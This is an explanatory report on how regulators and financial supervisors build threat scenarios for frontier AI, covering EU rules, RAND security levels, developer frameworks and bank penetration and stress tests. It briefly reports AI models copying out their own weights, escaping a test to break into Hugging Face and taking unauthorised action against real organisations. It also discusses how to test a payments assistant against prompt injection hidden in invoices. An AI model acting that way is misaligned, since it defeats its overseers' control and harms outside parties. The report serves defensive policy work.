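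The developer explains all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. This is useful because it gives the developer and the Office an agreed reason to reopen the assessment. The developer must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

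### The attackers a developer must keep out

Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The code therefore requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security must withstand. These include outside groups without state backing, which the code describes as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place, but no access to the developer's systems. This description is much more useful to a security engineer than the single sentence on cyberattack in Australia's design basis threat.

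The goal must also cover insiders, which under the code include an AI model that copies out its own weights. Foreign intelligence services fall under "other expected threat actors", so each developer decides whether it expects them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

The description of the outside group closely follows one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which bases security standards on an analysis of how attackers could steal a model. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level for each.

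| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
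| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights or help someone steal them, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and military takeover. It included a method if there was evidence of real use, if several experts said they knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company.

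These scores help determine which controls each level of the standard requires. A control against a method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. For example, eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one class of state attacker. Controls against these methods therefore appear only at level 4 or 5, and a company that needs to stop only criminals can leave them out. RAND adjusted the results after further consultation, partly because controls affect each other and some will fail. But a reader can still trace many requirements back to an attacker and a method, which is hard with ETSI's baseline standard.

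The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views on bribery, break-ins and attacks through suppliers varied widely. They also agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones, so the scores are least reliable for the levels that matter most to national security. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, because states keep their best methods secret.

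The definitions of the classes may also be outdated. RAND measured attackers by people and money two years before AI agents could break into hardened networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy cost about $50, so an amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for 20 attempts at that price. A real attack would probably be harder, but a regulator who uses the levels today should check what ten people with AI agents can do before assuming that such a group belongs in the third class.

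The levels have nevertheless become a common vocabulary. The code cites RAND's report as guidance that developers can compare their security against, and Google DeepMind uses the levels in its own safety policy. RAND has since extended the method to algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make models more capable. It found 44 ways to steal them and defined five more levels.

Level 5 is a long way off for most developers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or starting level 3, and that a few were perhaps starting level 4. No public data supports this guess, but if it was right, many developers were not yet fully protected against the group of ten in the code. Level 5 would be a reasonable point for the state to take over the main responsibility, as the IAEA's guide provides for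 nuclear sites.

### Who signed and what the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either. The Act applies to developers who offer their models in the EU whether or not they sign, but non-signatories have to show in some other way that they comply. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

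The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its powers when those aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

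The Hugging Face incident soon tested the arrangement. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

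The dispute matters for scenarios because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The code commits signatories to assess risks during development as well as after release. If the Act itself does not cover a model that escapes from a test, the Office would have little power to require scenarios about such escapes, even though they have already happened.

### What developers have written so far

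Most leading developers had their own safety frameworks before the code existed. These documents explain how a company will identify severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%.

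Of the 12 companies, only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the steps that lead to a harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help and holds the company to ransom or steals its intellectual property. In this scenario, the attack must cost much less than the same service on the black market, which gives evaluators something to measure. xAI described five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. None of the 12 published the probability or severity of its scenarios.

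Companies with good scenarios did not reliably have good controls. xAI had the second-highest score for risk modelling but scored zero for measures against theft, because it said only that it had "appropriate" security standards. Amazon scored highest for those measures (74%), with nearly three pages on its security, but only 11% for identifying risks. Neither document showed that the company's defences would stop an attack, because xAI did not describe its defences and Amazon did not describe the attack.

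Companies also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe for xAI but possibly not for OpenAI.

The scores measure what the companies promised in writing and are weak evidence of how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was good, and they ignored other documents, such as the reports that accompany new models. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another assessment that considered a wider range of evidence gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI, where the researchers work, also helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Emirati company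 G42. Some of the frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. The observations about particular gaps are more useful than the ranking because anyone can check them against the documents.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies writing cyber scenarios to specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It also compares the thresholds at which companies apply stronger safeguards. These thresholds are much less specific than the scenarios it recommends.

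| Developer | Attacker | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with moderate skill, such as an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Finding valuable new software flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
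| Meta | Not specified | Breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish (one of three thresholds) |

Most companies' thresholds are crossed when a model either gives a novice significant help with a sophisticated attack or carries out a whole attack on its own. The Forum admits that nobody has defined "significant", so each company has to use its own judgement. A company under pressure to release a model can therefore interpret the word leniently. If novices succeed 10% of the time without the model and 20% with it, one company could call the help significant because success has doubled, while another could call it insignificant because four novices in five still fail.

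Meta's threshold is more precise, but Meta would still have to interpret the evidence. If one of its models got through Zero Energy, Meta could argue that the simulated network doesn't count as a well-protected corporate network because it has no security team. Meta should decide which results would meet the threshold before it sees them.

The Forum also found that the frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled attackers, who might cause the most harm. Companies seem to assume that such attackers need AI less, although the GTG-1002 spies relied heavily on Claude. A developer could spend heavily on keeping state hackers away from its weights without assessing what those hackers could do with an ordinary account.

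### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law therefore specifies the outcome of a scenario and leaves the developer to work out how a model could contribute to it. The thresholds in companies' frameworks don't always match the law's. For example, an attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall below xAI's threshold.

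New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

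California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which can discourage developers from making precise promises. A promise to stop a release if novices complete an attack in more than 5% of trials is much easier to break than a promise to respond "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear on what counts as a violation. They also found that most of the 12 frameworks used discretionary language for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

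### When developers write the scenarios they are judged by

The code and the American laws all let a developer choose most of the scenarios against which a regulator will judge its models, which gives the developer an incentive to leave out inconvenient ones. Even an honest developer may leave some out, because its staff may find it hard to imagine that a model they have worked on for a year would help a terrorist, and nobody at the company has a strong reason to challenge them.

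The code gives developers a further incentive to omit scenarios. A developer can skip parts of the assessment, such as the tests by outside evaluators, for a new model that is similar to one already judged safe. One condition is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. The other conditions, which concern benchmark scores and known differences between the models, are harder to get around, so the loophole is fairly small.

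It still makes sense to let developers write scenarios, because they know what their models can do months before anyone else, and a regulator that wrote every scenario itself would miss whatever it didn't know about. RAND accepts that companies have information they can't responsibly share, but warns that one security team's "idiosyncratic view" can have consequences far beyond the company. Outsiders therefore need a way to challenge the scenarios.

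Audits are one way to find missing scenarios, but their value depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only checks whether the company followed its own framework will pass a company that tested three scenarios and ignored a fourth. The auditor also needs permission to say that a scenario is missing. Such permission was rare in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied. Anthropic's framework mentioned independent validation of threat modelling, but only for the security of Anthropic's models and not for the main risks.

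The code requires independent evaluators to test most new models with systemic risk. A developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. For security, the code requires outside reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and a developer that lacks expertise may not realize it.

### The cost of secrecy

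Outsiders need evidence to check a developer's work, but developers have reasons not to publish it. An attacker can learn from a full threat scenario which step is hardest, and from a full test report how much a model helps with that step. The code therefore lets developers protect their safeguards and commercial secrets by removing sensitive details from the summaries they publish.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. But readers can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that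 it could help other developers go faster.

The estimate matters for threat scenarios because faster progress brings a model to the next tier sooner. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so inside access made a difference. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere, since a faster race would leave everyone less time to prepare. But the redactions also protect its lead over competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

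Confidential reporting solves part of this problem. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. The Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This resembles the IAEA's prescriptive approach, in which the regulator keeps the threat information to itself. Confidential reporting works only if the Office has people who can spot a missing scenario in a long technical report, and the public still has to trust the Office's conclusions.

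Developers can also publish much of their scenario analysis with little danger. RAND published all 38 ways it identified to steal a model, with real examples for most of them, because someone who knows that spies bribe employees still doesn't know which employee to bribe. A developer could likewise publish the attacker, target, broad steps and harm in each scenario, and withhold the test questions, exactly where its model helped most, and any weaknesses in its safeguards. Outsiders could then at least see which scenarios were missing.

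Regulators could go further and give all developers a shared set of scenarios to assess alongside their own. The signatories already have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that could agree on the set. For example, it might include a novice who attacks a hospital with ransomware. If four developers rated their models' contribution to the attack as negligible and a fifth, with a similar model, rated it as serious, the Office would know whom to question first. A developer also couldn't lower its reported risk by leaving that scenario out. The set would have to change regularly, and its test tasks would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

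## How financial supervisors test firms against scenarios

Financial supervisors can have specialists attack a bank to test its defences, instead of judging them from its paperwork. In a threat-led penetration test, the specialists carry out a controlled attack on the bank's live systems, following scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers. Supervisors also run operational resilience stress tests, in which they assume that a severe disruption has already happened and assess whether the bank can keep its vital services running or restore them in time.

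### A controlled attack, step by step

Three schemes matter most in Europe. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes CBEST, the British scheme, as a targeted assessment of firms that matter to the whole financial system. The Bank runs it with its own Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). TIBER-EU is a common testing method from the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests a legal duty, and the central banks revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match it.

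| Scheme | Start | Firms covered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | 2014 | Firms important to the UK financial system | The regulators decide |
| TIBER-EU | 2018 | Firms that take part under national versions of the method | Varied by country before DORA |
| DORA | January 2025 | Larger financial firms that the authorities select | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |

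Suppose the authorities select the hypothetical bank with the AI payments assistant. A few of its employees, the control team, know about the test, but the security staff who would have to notice an attack do not. The control team and the supervisor first agree on the scope, which covers the functions whose failure would most hurt customers or other firms, and the systems behind them. Here they choose business payments. They also set targets for the testers, such as proving, without making the change, that they could alter a payee's account number.

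An intelligence company then studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for exposed servers, leaked passwords and the names of payments staff, and works out which groups have been attacking similar banks.

The company proposes scenarios based on this material. CBEST requires them to be plausible and severe for the services in scope, and the detailed rules under DORA require at least three. According to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the usual attackers in that year's tests were capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common routes were a compromised supplier, an insider and deception of staff. In one scenario for the bank, a criminal might phone the IT helpdesk, pose as a payments clerk and ask for a new password.

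The testers then attack the live systems. Under DORA this phase lasts at least 12 weeks, so that they can work slowly enough to avoid detection. If they get stuck, the control team can help, for example by giving them a valid login. This lets them look for weaknesses behind the defence that stopped them, but if they reach the payment system using that login, a supervisor should not conclude that an outsider could get that far.

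Afterwards, the testers and the defenders go through the attack together. The testers might explain that they copied a file of passwords at two in the morning, and the defenders might find that an alarm went off but someone dismissed it as false. The bank then plans its repairs. The Bank of England advises firms to base their plans on how much each repair reduces the risk, and to check both that the repairs have been made and that they work. Under DORA, the authority then issues an attestation that authorities in other EU countries accept, so a bank active in several countries doesn't have to repeat the test in each. The attestation confirms only that the bank did the test properly, not that it kept the attackers out.

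With preparation and repair planning, the whole process can easily take most of a year.

### What the testers find

The Bank's 2025 findings come from 13 tests, which revealed mostly ordinary weaknesses. Testers exploited unpatched and badly configured systems, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some firms gave accounts far more rights than they needed, or failed to separate their software development networks from those that run their services. Monitoring often missed the early stages of an attack. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre adds that Scattered Spider, a criminal group, has persuaded real helpdesks to reset passwords and the tokens for the second login step.

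The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. The Bank doesn't give the number of tactics that failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They also can't compare the total with the 2022 cycle. Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2022) reports over 350 findings from 14 firms, but these are weaknesses in the firms rather than tactics the attackers used.

American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* takes the 2025 results as a sign that basic gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions. The gaps may persist because firms are slow to repair what the testers find, or because the testers move on to other firms each year and find the same faults there. The published findings don't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because slow repairs call for pressure on the tested firms, while widespread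 faults call for more tests.

None of the weaknesses on the Bank's list concerns an AI system, but AI-enabled attacks can exploit them. An AI agent that finds a password in a spreadsheet can use it within seconds, so repairing ordinary faults is still one of the best defences against such attacks.

The firms also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and their scores beat the targets in all four areas. They scored lowest on planning, which includes deciding what intelligence they need. The Bank warns that weak planning can disconnect the intelligence from the business. For example, a firm may collect many warnings about attackers without changing which system it repairs first. Because the firms scored themselves, their planning could be weaker than the results suggest.

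### Starting after the break-in

In 2024 the ECB ran a cyber resilience stress test on 109 of the banks it supervises directly. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed, and a cyberattack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The banks had to show how they would activate their crisis plans, inform customers and authorities, work out which services the attack had affected, and restore their data from backups. All 109 answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems, and supervisors visited them to check.

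The ECB concluded that the banks had plans for response and recovery but needed to prepare for a wider range of scenarios, meet their own recovery targets, assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers, and estimate the losses from an attack more accurately. The evidence is much better for the 28 banks than for the other 81, because a questionnaire mainly shows what a bank intends to do. The ECB used the results in its yearly review of each bank, but not directly in its guidance on how much capital a bank should hold.

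Results like these depend heavily on how severe the scenario is. Suppose the bank with the payments assistant must restore business payments within 24 hours.

| What the attackers damaged | What the bank must do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The payments database | Restore last night's backup | 10 hours |
| The database and a week of backups | Find an older clean copy and re-enter a week of payments | 40 hours |
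| The database, the backups and the login system | Rebuild the login system first, then do the same | 90 hours |

The same bank passes in the first case and fails in the second and third. Supervisors usually ask for a scenario that is "severe but plausible", so much of the argument is about what counts as plausible. In July 2026 the Bank of England's governor told Parliament that AI raises the required standard, because it is likely to make attacks faster, more scalable and more complex (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). A faster attacker is more likely to reach the backups before the bank can disconnect them, which makes the second and third cases more plausible.

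A harsher scenario may also call for different preparations. Bailey mentions two that the Bank might expect for systems critical to financial stability. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which the firm reinstalls everything from scratch in an isolated environment, and the other is a stand-in facility, a reserve system that delivers a minimum level of service. If the bank had a stand-in that could pay wages and suppliers, it might meet the limit even in the worst case, because customers need their payments to arrive, whichever system sends them. Such facilities cost money and mostly sit idle, and in July the Bank was still considering them.

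Bailey also describes a disruption with no attacker, in which AI finds so many software flaws that firms have to install and check fixes much faster than before, and the haste leads to errors and outages. A penetration test is a poor way to study this because the testers have no attacker to imitate. A stress test can easily include such a scenario because it starts from the disruption.

### How AI entered the British tests

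In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial policy, asked for stress tests specific to AI. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems and urged regulators to give up their "wait and see" approach.

Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Her letter, quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, promised scenario analysis of AI investment, development and adoption to inform the Bank's wider stress tests. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was also studying with foreign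 counterparts how AI agents might affect trading.

By the end of the year the Bank of England had firmer plans, but they were mainly about cyberattacks. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that frontier AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It cited increasingly sophisticated agents and models that anyone can download, as well as recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the related exercises.

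| Exercise | Who takes part | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, October 2026 | The industry, through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Coordination exercise, December 2026 | Financial authorities | Several incidents involving frontier AI at the same time |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), 2027 | Financial firms | Disruption related to frontier AI, and recovery by single firms and the whole sector |

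The Bank is also revising CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. The December exercise is unusual because it tests the authorities themselves, who face decisions that a test of a single bank can't prepare them for. If three banks stopped making payments at once, the authorities would have to decide whether to keep the payment systems open late, what to tell the public, and which bank should get scarce specialist help first.

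The Bank and the FCA also surveyed firms, and 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profile within two years. This is decent evidence that firms take the subject seriously. It is less useful for deciding how severe a test should be, because the figure combines "moderate" and "high" answers and reflects firms' expectations, which news coverage may have strongly influenced.

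The new exercises don't fully address the concerns of the Treasury Committee, which was mainly worried about markets. Trading agents built on similar models could all react to bad news by selling, and prices could collapse without anyone hacking a bank. Testing for that would require a different kind of exercise. In October, a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how banks, insurers and investors affect each other under stress, but that the Bank had not decided. Its current scenario, about private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies but was designed before worries about AI became so widespread.

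### Few tests, at human speed

Thirteen tests cover very few of the sector's firms, since the PRA alone supervises well over a thousand. The regulators can defend this because they pick the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and each test needs scarce experts. But attackers can reach a well-tested bank through a small, untested firm. To address this, the regulators introduced STAR-FS in 2024, a similar scheme for a wider range of firms. They only encourage firms to use it, so it will probably attract those that already take security seriously.

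A test also goes out of date. Six months might pass between writing a scenario and finishing the test attack, and at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would more than double in that time. Over DORA's three-year interval between tests, it would grow about 200-fold. The three-year figure is very uncertain, but a scenario written for one test is clearly a poor guide to the attackers a bank will face just before the next.

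DORA's detailed rules partly allow for this, since one of the scenarios may be forward-looking and even fictional, without being based on current intelligence. Testers could use it to imitate an AI agent that no criminal group has yet deployed. Supervisors could also ask for short repeat tests of the most important steps between full tests, which would keep the evidence more up to date at a much lower cost than running full tests more often.

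The pace of the attack is harder to correct. Human testers have 12 weeks or more and use the time to stay hidden, while the fastest AI run through the simulated Zero Energy network took just over five hours. Suppose the testers need 20 days to get from their first login to the bank's payment system. An alarm goes off on the second day, the security team investigates 30 hours later, and the bank stops the attack. That is a good result against human testers, but if an agent could cover the same route in six hours, the investigation would begin about a day too late. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, lists the collapse of such time buffers among the main ways AI affects resilience (ESRB, 2026).

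One solution is to give the testers AI agents, which the revised CBEST might do. But a supervisor has good reason to hesitate before releasing an agent inside a live system that handles people's money, because agents in one of AISI's own tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers could instead run the agent on a copy of part of the bank's network and leave the live attack to humans.

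A cheaper method would use the joint review, where the testers and defenders already have a record of every step and alarm. They could recalculate the timing for an attacker who works 50 or 100 times as fast and see which responses would still have come in time. The result would be approximate, because a faster attacker may also set off more alarms.

Tests with AI-equipped attackers would also give regulators badly needed evidence on whether AI can reliably attack well-defended real targets. Bailey argued in July that success in a simulation does not by itself show that it can, and that the best models still struggled to work persistently and covertly. Zero Energy doesn't settle the question, because nobody was defending it. A controlled attack on a bank with an alert security team would test Bailey's doubt directly.

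### Results that stay private

Supervisors don't publish individual firms' test results. Bailey told Parliament that information about individual firms' preparedness cannot be made public, and described the sector only in aggregate. Published details would help attackers, as they would in AI developers' reports, and secrecy also makes firms more willing to cooperate.

The drawback is that other firms learn less, and outsiders can't check whether the tests lead to repairs. The regulators have become more open over time. Before they released the findings of the 2023 cycle, results had gone only to participating firms, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) explains that by its tenth year the programme was publishing its lessons for the entire sector. In July 2026 the Bank also launched a forum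 on frontier AI where firms, regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre exchange information. Its members are firms with access to advanced models, so a small bank without access may get the information late.

Regulators could publish more without helping attackers. For the whole sector, they could report how often testers reached their target, how often they needed help from the control team, how long they typically went unnoticed, and what share of old findings firms had fixed by the next test. Parliament could use these figures to judge whether defences are improving, which it can't do from a list of common weaknesses.

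### When one supplier fails many banks

Banks that each pass a stress test individually can still miss their recovery limits when the same event disrupts them all. Suppose six banks each show that they can restore payments in 20 hours, within a 24-hour limit, with help from the same specialist contractor. Each result is correct if the contractor is free, but the contractor has only two teams. If a failure at a shared cloud provider hits all six banks at once, two recover after 20 hours, two after 40 and two after 60, so four miss the limit.

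AI makes this problem more pressing because attackers can work on many targets at once, and because banks increasingly rely on the same few suppliers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists both rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers as sources of operational risk. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, points out that a supplier might shut down a shared service as a precaution, which would have the same effect on its customers as a failure.

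The October cloud exercise and the 2027 stress test address this limit most directly. Bailey wants such work to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once and spreads through technology supply chains. To make the 2027 test useful, the Bank should ask firms to name the contractors, backup sites and software they would need, so that it can add up the demand. If the Bank only collects each firm's estimated recovery time, it will repeat the six banks' mistake.

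Supervisors can also examine suppliers directly. Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026) explains that Britain's Critical Third Parties regime gives the Bank and the FCA powers to investigate non-financial firms that provide critical services to the sector, including cloud and AI companies. The government chooses the companies, and in July Bailey expected it to designate some within days. DORA also allows pooled tests, in which several financial firms that share a supplier take part in one controlled attack. These tests can show how an intruder would get from the supplier to its customers. But a cloud company is unlikely to let testers cause a real outage, so supervisors still need simulations to find out what happens if all the customers lose the service.

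### Testing a bank's own AI

Most of these changes concern attackers who use AI. A bank could defend well against them and still have a payments assistant that follows hidden instructions, since the criminals behind the false invoice don't need AI. The Bank of England doesn't say in its 2025 CBEST findings whether testers attacked any AI systems, so the findings aren't evidence that those systems are safe from such attacks.

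A threat-led test could include the assistant. The testers would set up a dummy business customer and email doctored invoices to its mailbox. But a language model may refuse an instruction nine times and obey it the tenth, so a single attempt proves little. If the assistant obeys 10% of the time, testers who send one invoice have a 90% chance of finding nothing. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, they need 29 independent attempts:

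1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

Sending 29 suspicious invoices would probably alert the security team and spoil the rest of the test, so it would be better to measure the obedience rate separately, for example in a sandbox. For the live attack, the control team could help the testers by arranging for the assistant to obey once, as if an attacker had found the right wording. The testers would then find out whether the payment software, the telephone check or the security team stops the payment.

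A resilience test of the same assistant would instead check whether the bank can manage without it. Suppose the assistant prepares 20,000 invoices a day, and the bank has to switch it off after an attack or because the supplier withdraws the model. If 50 employees can each process 100 invoices a day by hand, they get through 5,000, and the backlog grows by 15,000 a day. The bank would need a rule for which payments go first, and employees who still know how to make them by hand.

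## How financial supervisors turn scenarios into expectations

A supervisor learns about only one bank from a controlled attack. To influence all banks at once, supervisors publish letters, circulars and guidance in which they describe a threat and explain what they expect firms to do about it. Most of these expectations interpret existing rules. A bank that ignores an expectation hasn't necessarily broken the law, but will have to justify itself to its supervisor.

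### From a listed threat to a control

Early guidance on AI threats resembled a catalogue of threats and the controls for them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers attackers' use of AI for deepfakes, phishing and malware, as well as threats to a firm's own AI systems, such as data leaks and manipulated output. The German supervisor BaFin published guidance in December 2025 that treats AI systems as information and communication technology (ICT) under DORA and covers their risks from development to retirement.

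In October 2024, the New York Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it supervises about four threats: AI-enabled deception of staff, AI-enhanced cyberattacks, theft of the large amounts of personal data that AI systems use, and weaknesses at suppliers. The department explained how firms should apply the state's existing cybersecurity regulation to these threats, without adding new requirements.

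The letter's advice on deception of staff shows how it moves from a threat to a control. A criminal who has stolen an employee's password may still need to pass a second login check. They can clone the employee's voice if the bank confirms identities by telephone, or pose as a colleague and persuade the employee to read out a code sent by text message. The letter therefore advises firms to avoid text, voice and video as login checks and to consider digital certificates or physical security keys, which a deepfake can't imitate. These don't stop a cloned voice from persuading a logged-in employee to send money, so the letter also calls for training staff to verify unexpected transfer requests.

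A bank that still identifies customers or staff by voice can tell from this advice what it has to change. The advice is specific because a cloned voice defeats only some login checks, which the letter lists.

### Flaws exploited within hours

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Financial authorities then changed their scenarios to assume that attackers would exploit a new flaw much sooner and that more attacks would succeed.

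The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains the first change. AI models can now turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, while human experts used to need days or weeks. Researchers who found a flaw usually gave the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before they made the flaw public. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) points out that even a published fix can help attackers, because a model can work backwards from the fix to the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet.

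Faster patching brings the risk of outages that Bailey described, and the ESRB warns that too many fixes at once could force banks to choose between that risk and exposure to attack. Suppose suppliers publish 60 critical fixes a week for four weeks, and a bank's staff can test 20 a week. At the end, 160 of the 240 fixes are still untested, and the flaws they would repair remain open. If the bank installs those 160 without testing, and one in 50 breaks something important, it can expect about three outages.

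The second assumption follows partly from the skill and money an attack takes. If it takes less of either, more people can attempt it, and a bank has to take seriously some attackers it could once ignore. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

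### What each authority asked for

The responses came within three months. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) collects them for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors around the world.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Document | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Industry letter on AI | Models such as Mythos will make attacks more likely, faster and larger |
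| 8 May | Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Open letter | Act now on the basics: patch faster, expose fewer systems, test key controls |
| 15 May | Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury | Joint statement | Improve governance, handling of flaws, supplier management, data protection and recovery |
| 2 June | Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) | Circular to banks | Recheck defences against attacks at machine speed, and improve recovery |
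| 7 July | ESRB | Warning, adopted on 25 June | Authorities should reflect the risk in their supervision, and the EU needs access to new models |
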